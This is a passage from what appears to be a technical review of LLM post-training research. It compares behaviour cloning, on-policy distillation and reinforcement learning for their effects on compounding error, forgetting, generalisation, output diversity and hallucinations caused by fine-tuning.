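- The model must be able to represent the expert's policy. If it can't, a penalty that grows with the horizon can come back.
- The total reward must stay bounded as answers get longer, as it does when an answer is either right or wrong. If every token can earn reward, the loss grows in proportion to T, which is still better than T².
- The model must use the same parameters at every position, as the transformers behind language models do. With separate parameters for each step there is more to learn in a longer task, and DAgger can then have a real advantage.
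- The expert must always act the same way in the same situation. If it doesn't, the guarantee improves more slowly with data, so that halving the lost reward can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

Labelers word the same answer in different ways, so the slower rate applies to them. With right-or-wrong rewards, that rate still does not depend on length. Foster and colleagues also proved that no method that queries the expert during training can beat these guarantees for every kind of policy.

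Their experiments are mostly consistent with this. For a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the imitator did no worse on long runs than on short ones. In the language task, which was to close brackets in the right order, the loss did rise with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert, which needed a more complex network for longer sequences. This matters for chatbots because longer answers are often harder to write.

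The theorem describes the policy that minimises the loss on the demonstrations, but a real network only gets close to that policy. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cloned a walking controller under nearly ideal conditions, with plenty of data and an expert that the network could represent. The error on single actions fell smoothly during training, but the reward over 1,000 steps swung sharply, sometimes between one update and the next. Unlimited data didn't stop the swings, but averaging the network's weights over recent updates greatly reduced them. Some of what looks like compounding error is therefore noise from the training algorithm, which developers can reduce without further input from the expert.

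### A teacher that comments on every token

DAgger is impractical with human labelers, but another language model, the teacher, can serve as the expert cheaply. This is called on-policy distillation, and DeepSeek and NVIDIA use it to merge their specialist models. The student model writes an answer, and training moves its token probabilities closer to the teacher's after the same prefixes, usually by minimising the reverse KL divergence from student to teacher. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the loss for that token is ln(0.5/0.05), about 2.3. If the teacher gave it 0.9, the loss is about −0.6, so training favours tokens that the teacher considers more likely than the student does.

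RLHF differs from cloning in two ways. It trains the model on its own text, and it replaces imitation with judgements about which answers are better. On-policy distillation helps to explain RLHF because it makes only the first change. The student is still trained to imitate its teacher, and nobody judges whether the finished answer is good.

*SOD* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the approaches on maths, science and coding problems that a model solves using tools. The students were Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is reinforcement learning that uses the average reward of several attempts as its baseline. The scores are percentages averaged over four benchmarks.

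| Training | Text | Feedback | 0.6B student | 1.7B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 12.2 | 17.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Curated solutions | Copy every token | 9.0 | 25.9 |
| GRPO | Student's own | One reward per attempt | 11.3 | 25.4 |
| On-policy distillation | Student's own | Teacher's probability for every token | 20.0 | 36.3 |

On-policy distillation beat supervised fine-tuning by about 10 points for both students. The gap may not be due only to training on the student's own text, because the fine-tuning used a separate set of about 3,000 curated solutions instead of the teacher's answers. The comparison with GRPO is more informative because both methods train on the student's own text, yet GRPO left the smaller student slightly worse than it started. A small model seldom solves a hard problem, so under GRPO it seldom gets a reward to learn from, whereas in distillation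 the teacher gives feedback on every token.

Judgements still affected the experiment indirectly, because the students imitated a teacher that had been trained with rewards. The teacher was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that Zhong and colleagues had first trained with GRPO, and it scored 61.6.

Compounding errors also reappeared in tool use. When a student made a faulty tool call, the tool's wrong output became part of the prefix, and later steps quickly drifted away from anything the teacher would have written. The teacher's predictions became less certain there, so its advice was least reliable where the student most needed help. In DAgger's terms, the expert could no longer recover. Zhong and colleagues' remedy, SOD, reduces the weight of the teacher's advice as the two models diverge. If they disagree four times as much at a later step as at the first, the advice there counts about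 a quarter as much. SOD scored 24.2 and 43.0 with the two students, but it also adds the GRPO reward, so the reweighting may not account for the whole gain.

If cloning has no horizon penalty, it is unclear why training on the student's own text helps. Two papers from June 2026 give different explanations, and each drops one of the assumptions behind Foster and colleagues' result.

### When the expert makes mistakes

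*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the demonstrations come from a noisy expert, which at each step makes a good choice with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws from a noise distribution. The learner should match the good expert behind the noise, so copying mistakes such as typos does not count as success.

If each token is noisy with probability η, a demonstration of T tokens is free of noise with probability (1 − η)^T. With 5% noise, that is about one demonstration in 28,500 at 200 tokens and one in 800 million at 400 tokens. In the rest, every token after the first noisy one follows a prefix that the good expert might never have produced. Sriraman and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially with length, even if the learner knows the noise rate and the noise distribution.

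Querying the noisy expert on the learner's own text avoids this. The expert's suggestion for one token doesn't become part of the prefix for the next, so a bad suggestion affects only the advice for that token. The number of queried answers needed then grows at most as T², up to constants. That guarantee again assumes known noise. For unknown noise, Sriraman and colleagues prove a guarantee that doesn't depend on length, provided that the good expert always makes the same choice and the noise is limited and spread thinly over many tokens.

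They tested the idea on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, step by step. With a clean expert, the student learned fastest through supervised fine-tuning. They then gave the expert a 20% chance of error at each token and replaced everything after its first error with noise. The student learned nothing through supervised fine-tuning, or through standard on-policy distillation even after more than a million interactions. It reached perfect accuracy only with their own variant, in which it always writes its most probable token instead of sampling. This keeps random errors out of the prefixes used to get the expert's feedback. In this test, training on the student's own text therefore worked only when that text was free of such errors.

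This test and a second one, on grade-school maths problems, were both harsh. In the second, the "noisy" teacher was a small Gemma model sampled at such a high temperature that its accuracy fell from 60% to 0%. These experiments show the mechanism, but real demonstrations are rarely this bad.

### When the student cannot copy the teacher

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, study clean experts that the student may be unable to represent. They first tested an expert that the student could represent. They trained a model with reinforcement learning to make the expert, then trained the starting model to imitate it. After supervised fine-tuning on the expert's answers, the student fully matched the expert on an arithmetic puzzle and on maths problems. On-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. When the demonstrations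 came from a source that the student couldn't represent, such as the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the student fell well short of that source after supervised fine-tuning.

Their explanation applies even to a task with a single step, where errors can't compound. Imagine an expert that solves a problem with a clever shortcut beyond the student's ability. The student could learn a longer solution, but the expert writes that one only once in 1,000 answers. Zhang and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the number of answers needed by any method that learns from a fixed set of them grows in proportion to this rarity, here by a factor of 1,000. This holds even though the expert is always right and a perfect student is possible.

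If the student writes the longer solution itself, the teacher can score it directly. Under a second theorem, following those scores leads to correct answers if, among the student policies that score highly, the teacher's preferences besides correctness don't make up for wrong answers. For example, a teacher that favours short answers is harmless if every student policy that solves the problems must write long solutions. Under a third theorem, the starting model must also already write good answers reasonably often, which is the same exploration limit that reinforcement learning has.

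The choice of teacher therefore matters a lot. Zhang and colleagues separately distilled two 7-billion-parameter teachers into the same 1.5-billion-parameter student. The student's average score on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a maths competition for school students, rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with one teacher but to only 27.1% with the other.

The two papers disagree on whether on-policy distillation beats supervised fine-tuning even when student and teacher share an architecture. Sriraman and colleagues motivate their theory with reports that it does, while Zhang and colleagues found no such advantage in their tests. The theorems are compatible because they address different goals. Zhang and colleagues measured whether the student could match the expert, flaws included, while Sriraman and colleagues ask the student to do better than a flawed expert. Zhang and colleagues' experts were also about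 as easy to copy as an expert can be, since they were only one round of reinforcement learning away from their students.

Labelers are harder to copy because they make mistakes and draw on knowledge and habits that a model may be unable to reproduce. Both reasons for training on the model's own text therefore probably apply to human demonstrations. RLHF trains on that text, and its rewards depend on what the model writes both before and after a mistake. But the theorems above don't directly cover RLHF, because they assume an expert that can either give token-by-token advice on the student's own text or assign a probability to the student's whole answer. A labeler who compares two finished answers does neither, so if both answers put the moon landing in 1959, the labeler can only choose the one that makes less serious errors afterwards.

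## Forgetting, generalisation and variety after each kind of training

Fine-tuning a model for one job can make it worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a model that learns chemistry from demonstrations may lose some of its ability to write code. In the experiments so far, training a model on its own answers causes much less forgetting than training it to copy someone else's.

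### What a model loses when it learns something new

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) make the most thorough comparison of forgetting after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning in *RL's Razor*. They fine-tuned a small chat model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on maths problems, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can in a simulator. Both methods used the same prompts. In maths and chemistry, the SFT model learned to copy correct answers written by DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, common sense and programming, and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

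Gentler training reduces forgetting with both SFT and reinforcement learning, so comparing one model from each would prove little. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks stayed almost flat as accuracy on the new task rose, whereas with SFT they fell. In maths, even a small gain came with a sharp drop, while in chemistry and tool use the losses became steep only near the highest accuracies. The larger 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen started from higher scores but showed the same trade-off when trained on chemistry with SFT.

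The researchers then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under any training method. The best predictor they found was the KL divergence from the starting model to the tuned model, averaged over prompts from the new task. A developer can compute this without testing the old abilities, which for a language model are too numerous to list. The result is a bit surprising, since the prompts have nothing to do with the abilities that the model loses.

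Testing the idea properly takes hundreds of training runs, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy version. A small network first learned to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. It then trained on digits alone, and any label with the right parity counted as correct, so a picture of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. One version of SFT trained the network to label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Under reinforcement learning, it could settle on any correct labels. The researchers measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

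When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL divergence, the runs from both methods fell on a single curve, which accounted for 96% of the variation (R² = 0.96). The size of the change in the network's weights predicted forgetting much less well, with an R² of 0.34 to 0.58 depending on how they measured it. In the language models, the R² for KL divergence was 0.71, a weaker fit that they attribute to noisy estimates of both forgetting and KL divergence. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows why a large shift on one task should damage performance on another.

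### The nearest correct policy

If distance from the starting model is what matters, SFT should forget little when its demonstrations stay close to what the model would have written. In the toy task, the researchers could calculate which always-correct labels were closest to the starting model's own outputs, and they called these the oracle distribution. SFT on those labels forgot even less than reinforcement learning did. SFT on labels from a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's own trade-off. So imitation can cause little forgetting if the demonstrations are suitable, at least in the toy task, the only place the researchers tried the oracle.

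The Canberra example shows what such text would look like for a language model. To make the model always correct while changing it as little as possible, remove "Sydney" and "I don't know" and rescale the two correct wordings, which started at 0.05 and 0.60. Their probabilities become 0.05/0.65 = 0.077 and 0.60/0.65 = 0.923. The KL divergence from this new policy to the starting one is −ln 0.65, or 0.43 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Any other policy that is always correct is further away:

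| Policy that is always correct | Demonstrated wording | Other correct wording | KL from new policy to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted own answers | 0.077 | 0.923 | 0.43 nats |
| Only the common wording | 0 | 1 | 0.51 nats |
| Even split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.06 nats |
| Only the demonstrated wording | 1 | 0 | 3.00 nats |

A labeler who writes a demonstration doesn't know that the model rarely uses its wording. Training the model until it fully copies this wording causes about seven times as much divergence as is needed for the same accuracy.

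Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the policy closest to the starting one among the always-correct policies that the model can represent, even without a KL penalty. The proof treats each update as two steps and shows that repeating them leads to this policy. The first step keeps only the correct answers from the current policy, which gives the reweighted distribution in the table's first row. The second fits the model to those answers.

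These conditions are hard to meet, because the policies that the model can represent must form a family with a simple geometry, and those of a neural network generally don't. Each update must also fit the reweighted answers completely, or leave errors that add up to a finite total. Plain gradient steps don't do this in the Canberra example. Reweighting keeps the two correct wordings at their original ratio of 12 to 1, but a single reward step of the size used earlier raises it to about 14.5 to 1, because the push on each answer is proportional to its probability. Once many small steps have made the model right 90% of the time, the ratio is nearly 30 to 1. So reinforcement learning can lose variety even when the model stays fairly close to where it started.

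The divergence minimised in the theorem also runs in the opposite direction to the best predictor of forgetting: from the new policy to the starting one, rather than from the starting policy to the new one. This may not matter much in practice, since the theorem's version predicted forgetting almost as well in the toy task, with an R² of 0.93.

### Own answers or negative examples

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether training on the model's own text or penalising bad answers protected old abilities by training the chemistry model with one method from each cell of the earlier two-by-two table. GRPO did both, and SFT did neither. SimPO learned from fixed pairs in which another model had written the wrong answers, so it penalised bad answers without using the model's own text. 1–0 Reinforce is rejection sampling with new samples at every step, so the model trains only on its own correct answers.

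1–0 Reinforce preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, and SimPO forgot about as much as SFT. The two methods that trained on the model's own answers also reached the same accuracy with much smaller KL divergences. Negative examples therefore had little effect on forgetting, and most of the difference came from whether the model had written the training answers itself. The result covers only one task and one small model, but it agrees with the earlier arithmetic, in which training on correct samples alone also lowered the probability of "Sydney".

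Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, found the same difference between the methods but give another explanation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model on seven question-answering tasks, one after another. By the end, accuracy on each task had fallen from its peak by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, the score fell from 47.5% to 30.6% after SFT but rose to 48.3% after GRPO. SFT on all seven tasks at once still reduced it to 33.2%, so training on them in sequence wasn't the only problem.

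A common remedy for forgetting is to mix old examples into the new training data. In a shorter sequence of three tasks with a smaller model, mixing in 25% old examples reduced SFT's average fall from 4.4 points to 2.8, but GRPO's average fall was only 0.4 points.

Part of the gap may come from SFT's learning rate, which was ten times GRPO's. GRPO also learned less on some tasks. On questions about medical images, the model's score rose from 21.8% to 41.3% with GRPO and to 62.2% with SFT. A developer who needs the model to learn something it can barely do may accept some forgetting for SFT's larger gain.

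Lai and colleagues think GRPO causes less forgetting than SFT because its updates are selective. Under GRPO, a prompt whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong doesn't change the model. SFT pushes the model towards the reference answer even on those prompts, and they think these extra updates damage what the model already knows. They ruled out the KL penalty as the main cause because removing it barely changed average accuracy on the seven tasks (60.0% to 59.5%). However, training became unstable without the penalty, and they had to restart it several times from earlier checkpoints.

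Shenfeld and colleagues thought Lai's group was crediting negative examples, and their four-way comparison is evidence against that. Selective updates, the explanation in the June 2026 revision, are harder to rule out. Like GRPO, 1–0 Reinforce doesn't change the model on a prompt it always gets wrong, and on a prompt it always gets right, the updates cancel on average. Because both methods are selective in much the same way, the comparison can't separate this explanation from Shenfeld's. The two explanations may even describe the same thing, because a method that learns only from the model's own successes is unlikely to change it much.

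One of Lai and colleagues' results fits poorly with their explanation, which they describe as empirically motivated and not formally proven. They tried removing the prompts that the model had answered wrongly on every one of a few attempts before training. Such prompts should cause few updates, yet without them the average fall grew from 2.3 points to 4.5.

### New rules and harder problems

Besides forgetting earlier abilities, a model can fail to generalise, meaning that a new skill stops working when the task changes. The best-known comparison of how the two kinds of training generalise is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. It trained with jacks, queens and kings all worth 10, then was tested with them worth 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation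 task, it learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead.

Both methods started from the same lightly fine-tuned model and used equal amounts of computation. The figures are the percentage of games solved in the card task and the percentage of correct steps in navigation, both under the changed rules.

| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
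|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards shown in images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation from images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

In every case, reinforcement learning improved the model's performance and further SFT reduced it. In navigation from text, SFT removed an ability the model already had. The results were similar when the pictures changed. After training on routes in New York, the model's success rate on routes in other cities rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 11.1% with SFT.

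The slogan leaves out some of what Chu and colleagues found. Reinforcement learning failed when they started from the base model, because its long, rambling answers gave the checking program nothing to score. It also couldn't fix a model that had already had too much SFT. Some of the benefit came from letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the checking program. In the text card game, accuracy under the new rules rose by about 6 points when the model could make up to ten attempts, but by 0.5 points with a single attempt.

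In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) attribute SFT's poor generalisation to the training data. They repeated the card game with other models and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained the models on Sokoban with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then tested them with letters, numbers or symbols instead. After ordinary SFT, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of the puzzles with the original commands and none with the new ones.

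The researchers then told the model to answer with numbers, but the game still accepted only the original words. The model succeeded 93% of the time, which means it had kept its skill at the puzzle but stopped using the instructions. The instructions had been identical in every training example, so ignoring them had never hurt its performance.

Lin and colleagues varied the meanings of the commands and face cards across the demonstrations and added written reasoning before each answer. The table gives Qwen's success rates in percent.

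| Training | Sokoban, original commands | Sokoban, letters as commands | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards worth 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 6 |
| SFT, varied instructions | 91 | 92 | 9 | 7 |
| SFT, reasoning | 100 | 73 | 28 | 86 |
| SFT, both changes | 100 | 97 | 40 | 89 |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 90 | 76 | 10 | 80 |

With both varied instructions and written reasoning, SFT beat reinforcement learning on every test in the table. But on the card values from the experiment by Chu's group, varied instructions alone raised success only from 6% to 7%. Those values require arithmetic that the model had not practised, and the improvement there came from the written reasoning. Lin and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that varied instructions effectively resolve the failures that Chu's group reported.

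That reasoning also came from reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B model on each task with rewards, sampled 16 answers per prompt and kept the correct ones. So their experiment shows that SFT can pass on what a model learned through reinforcement learning, much as in the toy task with digits. It doesn't show that demonstrations from people would work as well. Their reinforcement learning baseline was also sometimes weak, as with a Llama model that solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles of the kind it had trained on.

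They also tried keeping the model close to its starting point by penalising changes to its weights during SFT. With the strongest penalty, the Llama model's success with letters as commands rose from 0% to 48%, while its success with the original commands fell from 92% to 77%. The penalty helped the model keep following instructions but made it learn the puzzle less well. Varied demonstrations avoided most of that drop.

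*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the training examples to narrow the gap in generalisation in models that read images.

### Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers

If the source of the text matters most, developers could keep the simple SFT loss and change only the training text. Two papers from early 2026 do this and call it on-policy SFT, but they define the term differently.

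Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, wanted to shorten the reasoning that some models write before answering. They started from GRPO and removed the KL penalty, the comparison with other answers to the same prompt, and all the graded rewards for length. This left 1–0 Reinforce with a length limit, in which the model writes several solutions, a program discards any that are wrong or longer than 3,500 tokens, and the model trains on the rest with the ordinary SFT loss.

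For a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the average solution shrank from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, and average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 59.0% to 59.9%. A GRPO-based method with the same kind of length limit reached 56.8%, with slightly longer solutions. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the GRPO-based method's penalties did harm, because it treated a correct solution just over the limit the same as a wrong one.

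They also tested how recent the model's own text had to be. In a variant with the same filter and loss, the model wrote enough solutions for 50 training steps at once and trained on them all before writing new ones. This time the solutions became only a little shorter and accuracy fell substantially. Text the model had written up to 50 steps earlier was evidently no longer close enough to what it would currently write.

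On-policy SFT in this form needs a model that can already solve the problems. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called hinted decoding for problems that the model gets wrong. It runs the same model twice at each token, once with only the question and once with a correct reference solution as well, and combines the two sets of probabilities. The hinted version's probabilities dominate where it is confident, which tends to be at the steps that decide the answer. Where it is unsure, usually about style, the unhinted version's probabilities count for more. The resulting solutions are usually correct and mostly in the model's own style. The researchers discard the incorrect ones and add solutions that the model got right by itself.

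Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 33.5% on competition maths and 61.8% on general reasoning tests. Copying DeepSeek R1's solutions directly lowered these scores to 30.1% and 59.9%. Training on the rewritten solutions instead raised the maths score to 36.6%, but general reasoning still fell to 60.3%, so rewriting only slightly reduced forgetting. The comparison includes DPO and other methods that learn from a fixed batch of the model's answers, but not reinforcement learning on new answers generated during training.

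The same experiments cast doubt on Wu and colleagues' one-line correction to the SFT loss. Zhang, Liu and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each method, because changing the loss also changes the effective step size. After this tuning, the base version of the model scored 17.1% on competition maths when trained with the correction, against 23.9% with ordinary SFT. Changing how much each copied token counts seems a less reliable fix than changing the text.

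### Less variety

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared RLHF with SFT on summarisation and instruction-following. The RLHF models did better on new inputs, and their advantage grew as those inputs became less like the training data. But their outputs were much less varied. The researchers concluded that developers faced a trade-off between generalisation and diversity.

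Losing variety affects more than a model's style. A user who asks for ten story ideas wants ten different ones, and a model that tries a hard problem many times benefits from trying different approaches. The second kind of variety is easier to test, by measuring the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts. If training makes the model repeat one approach, this share should fall even if average accuracy does not.

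Zhao and colleagues reported the share of problems their models solved at least once in 16 or 64 attempts. After on-policy SFT, the share went from 73.5% to 73.6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 84.6% to 85.7% for the 7-billion-parameter one. A GRPO-based method with a similar length limit lowered the larger model's share to 79.8%, while another reinforcement learning method raised it to 86.1%. Training a model on its own answers therefore doesn't always narrow the range of problems it can solve.

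Sampling temperature can decide the outcome of training a model on its own solutions. Zhao and colleagues had the model write its training solutions at temperature 1.0. At 0.3 or 0.6, the solutions became too short and accuracy dropped, and in some runs it collapsed. Lower temperatures favour tokens that are already likely, so a model that keeps training on its own low-temperature text produces less varied text each time.

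These maths results don't settle the question for RLHF. A model can solve as many problems as before and still phrase every answer alike, and wording doesn't affect the score from a program that checks only the final answer. It does affect the score from a reward model trained on people's choices, so if labelers tend to prefer one tone or layout, RLHF will favour it across all kinds of prompts.

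## How copying correct answers can teach a model to make things up

Even when labelers try to get every fact right, training a model on their demonstrations can make it state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. Labelers decide what to assert based on what they know. The model learns to assert the same kinds of things, whether or not it has the knowledge to support them.

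### The mismatch argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained the problem in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. According to the AI news site The Decoder, he pictured a base model as containing a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers off the graph. Suppose a demonstration asks for the genre of Star Wars and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". If the graph contains that fact, the model learns to look up an answer and state it. Now suppose another demonstration asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the graph doesn't contain it. The labeler's answer, "Solo", is correct, but the model has no fact to look up, so it can only learn to produce a film title anyway.

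Goldberg repeated the argument in more detail the same month. He points out that the model might memorise the new answer, which is harmless but of little use, since fine-tuning is meant to improve answers to other questions. If the model generalises from the example instead, it learns to make up plausible answers when it lacks the facts. The problem therefore gets worse as fine-tuning works better. Goldberg limits the argument to questions that the model has to answer from memory. It doesn't apply to summaries, where the prompt contains the facts, or to stories, which are meant to be invented.

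Copying also does damage when the labeler writes "I don't know" to a question that the model could have answered, because it trains the model to withhold correct answers. Goldberg raises this problem for models trained to copy the answers of another model that has learned different facts.

### A hundred questions

An invented example shows the size of both effects. A labeler answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and writes "I don't know" to the other 10. The model knows the answers to 50 of those 90 questions and to none of the other 10. Of the 50 questions the model can't answer, the labeler answered 40 and abstained on 10.

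Suppose nothing in a question reveals whether the labeler could answer it. The model then minimises the behaviour cloning loss by abstaining on unfamiliar questions as often as the labeler did on such questions, which is one time in five. On 100 new questions of the same kind, the best possible imitator gives 50 correct answers, says "I don't know" 10 times and makes up about 40 answers.

Abstaining more often would be more honest, but training penalises it. If the model abstains on unfamiliar questions with probability $p$, its average loss on the decision whether to answer is

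$$-0.2 \ln p - 0.8 \ln (1-p).$$

This is 0.50 at $p = 0.2$ and 3.69 at $p = 0.99$. Even a model that could predict perfectly which questions the labeler can't answer would abstain on exactly those 10 and still make up the other 40 answers.

If the labeler instead knows 50 answers and the model knows 90, including those 50, the labeler writes "I don't know" to 40 questions that the model could answer. The best imitator therefore withholds about 44% of what it knows, and it always abstains on the 10 questions that neither can answer.

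| | Correct | Made up | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler who knows 90 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Model that knows 50, copying that labeler | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Labeler who knows 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Model that knows 90, copying that labeler | 50 | 0 | 50 |

A real labeler knows more than the model about some subjects and less about others, so the same dataset can teach both habits. Ideally, the labeler would write "I don't know" exactly when the model doesn't know the answer, but the labeler can't tell when that is.

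*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses a related problem using two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the one with the prize. A model trained on recordings of the expert, but without the expert's information, learns that each box gets opened half the time and that a prize always follows. When it acts alone, it picks a box at random, which matches how often the expert opened each one. It then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half, because the choice of box in the recordings was reliable evidence of where the prize was.

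A language model can make the same mistake in text. If it guesses that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may then describe the parliament in Sydney, because confident statements in the demonstrations were nearly always true. Ortega and colleagues show that the correct calculation treats the model's own choice as an intervention, which carries no information about the boxes. They also note that the problem is smaller when the input reveals what the expert knew, which fits Goldberg's exemption for summaries.

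### What happened when a model learned new facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the argument in a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, on short factual questions about topics such as people, places and authorship.

They first had to find out what the model knew. For each question they used ten prompts with different solved examples, and for each prompt they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 sampled ones. They then sorted each question into one of four categories based on its 170 answers.

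| Category | Before fine-tuning | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most probable answer always correct | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Most probable answer sometimes correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Only sampled answers sometimes correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
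| Unknown | No answer correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The researchers then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new questions was usually highest after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned everything in the training set, but it was less accurate on new questions.

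A simple linear formula described the results well (R² = 0.86):

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U,$$

where $K$ and $U$ are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far, each as a share of the training set. When half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should cost 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. In the experiment with that mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after full training.

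Training only on unknown facts did the most harm. Accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after full training. On HighlyKnown test questions, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%, so the model now failed on many facts it had reliably known. Accuracy also suffered on seven kinds of question that never appeared in training, where the coefficients were +3.2 for known facts and −3.0 for unknown ones. Gekhman and colleagues thought the model had probably learned a general habit of answering without grounds.

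Early stopping prevents nearly all of this harm, though. At the best stopping point, deleting all the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy, because the model had hardly begun to learn them. This matters in practice because few developers make 50 passes over their data. Gekhman and colleagues caution that early stopping may work less well on a mixture of many tasks, each with its own best stopping point. They also tested only one model, and only on short answers.

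Their other remedy was to replace the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know", in line with the 100-question example. The table shows the effect when half the training facts were known and half unknown, as percentages of all test questions calculated from their results.

| Labels for unknown facts | Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | Best stopping point | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
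| True answers | Full | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Best stopping point | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" | Full | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

At the best stopping point, relabelling reduced correct answers by about 7 points and wrong answers by about 35 points. Accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer no longer fell with longer training and stayed at 61.8%.

Later studies also found that fine-tuning teaches facts poorly. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned model reached up to 80% accuracy on questions similar to its training data but recalled nothing about new entities with uncommon names. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that training on unknown facts increased hallucination on other tasks too. Even a small amount of unknown data markedly increased hallucination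 when all the training data of one type, such as facts about one kind of thing, was new to the model.

### Guessing or forgetting

Gekhman and colleagues measured hallucination by the fall in test accuracy, which could have two causes. The model might have learned to guess, as the mismatch argument predicts, or learning new facts might have damaged its knowledge of old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*.

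The researchers began by reproducing the effect on newer open models. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before training. Its accuracy peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed high when they trained the model on known facts alone. It also stayed at 93% when they updated only the network's attention layers, which let the model learn the question format but almost none of the new facts.

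Next, they invented places and taught the model which country each one was in. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena (Bergamo and Pasadena), while others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Training on a million invented places with realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the random identifiers never reduced it by more than 4. If the harm came from a general habit of asserting things without knowledge, both kinds should have been about equally harmful. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 places, partly realistic names reduced accuracy by an intermediate amount.

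Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference. The model has similar internal representations of Bergadena and Milan, so an update that links Bergadena to Greece also partly links Milan to Greece. They largely prevented this by adding a KL penalty that kept the model's token probabilities close to those of a copy saved early in training. This reduced the fall from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Penalising changes to the weights helped much less, which fits the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that KL divergence predicts forgetting better than the size of the weight changes.

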